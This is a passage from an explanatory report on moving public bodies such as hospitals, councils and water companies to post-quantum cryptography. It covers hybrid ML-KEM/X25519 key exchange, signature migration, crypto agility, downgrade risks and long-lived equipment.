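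A council whose web host supports post-quantum key agreement may only need to change its settings, but old hospital systems that no longer receive updates may have to wait until they are replaced. A hospital with limited staff should first deal with flaws that let an attacker take over its servers, because someone who controls a server can read the records there without breaking any encryption. Even Valsorda, who wants to move very quickly, accepts that such flaws might matter more than cryptography.

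### If the new methods fail too

HAWK looked strong for two years, and Anthropic has lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A public body could reasonably worry that if it replaces an old method, the new one will also turn out to be weak.

The usual approach is a hybrid key exchange, in which two computers agree one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then mix them into a single key. An attacker has to recover both secrets to get the key. If each method had a 10% chance of failing within ten years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. The real chance is probably higher, because the same AI models may find weaknesses in both.

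The most widely available hybrid combines ML-KEM with X25519, which uses one of the curves Valsorda suspects. If he is right, ML-KEM may provide nearly all the protection. The hybrid should still be at least as strong as ML-KEM alone and is much safer than staying with X25519 alone. The NSA used to discourage hybrids but now accepts this one.

Signatures take longer to fix than key exchange, which protects each connection as soon as both ends use the new method. A computer that accepts both old and new signatures can still accept a forged old one, so the hospital is safe only when all its machines reject the old kind.

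Organisations can also design systems so that they can change cryptographic methods again while keeping the systems secure and running. NIST calls this crypto agility. For example, if a department has 40 programs that all get their encryption from one shared component, its staff can change the method once and test the programs instead of rewriting each one. The UK NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats crypto agility as part of the move to post-quantum cryptography.

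Agility can create its own weakness. If two systems support several encryption methods, an attacker may be able to trick them into using the weakest one they share. Staff therefore have to switch off old methods once every system they deal with can use the new ones.

Long-lived equipment is the hardest to change. The NSA warns that the methods a device uses to check its own software may be difficult to update after purchase. A water company that buys a pump controller in 2027 may keep it until the 2040s. If the controller can check only elliptic-curve signatures, the company may eventually have to replace the whole device. Irish public bodies can avoid some of that cost by asking for post-quantum signatures in contracts they sign now.
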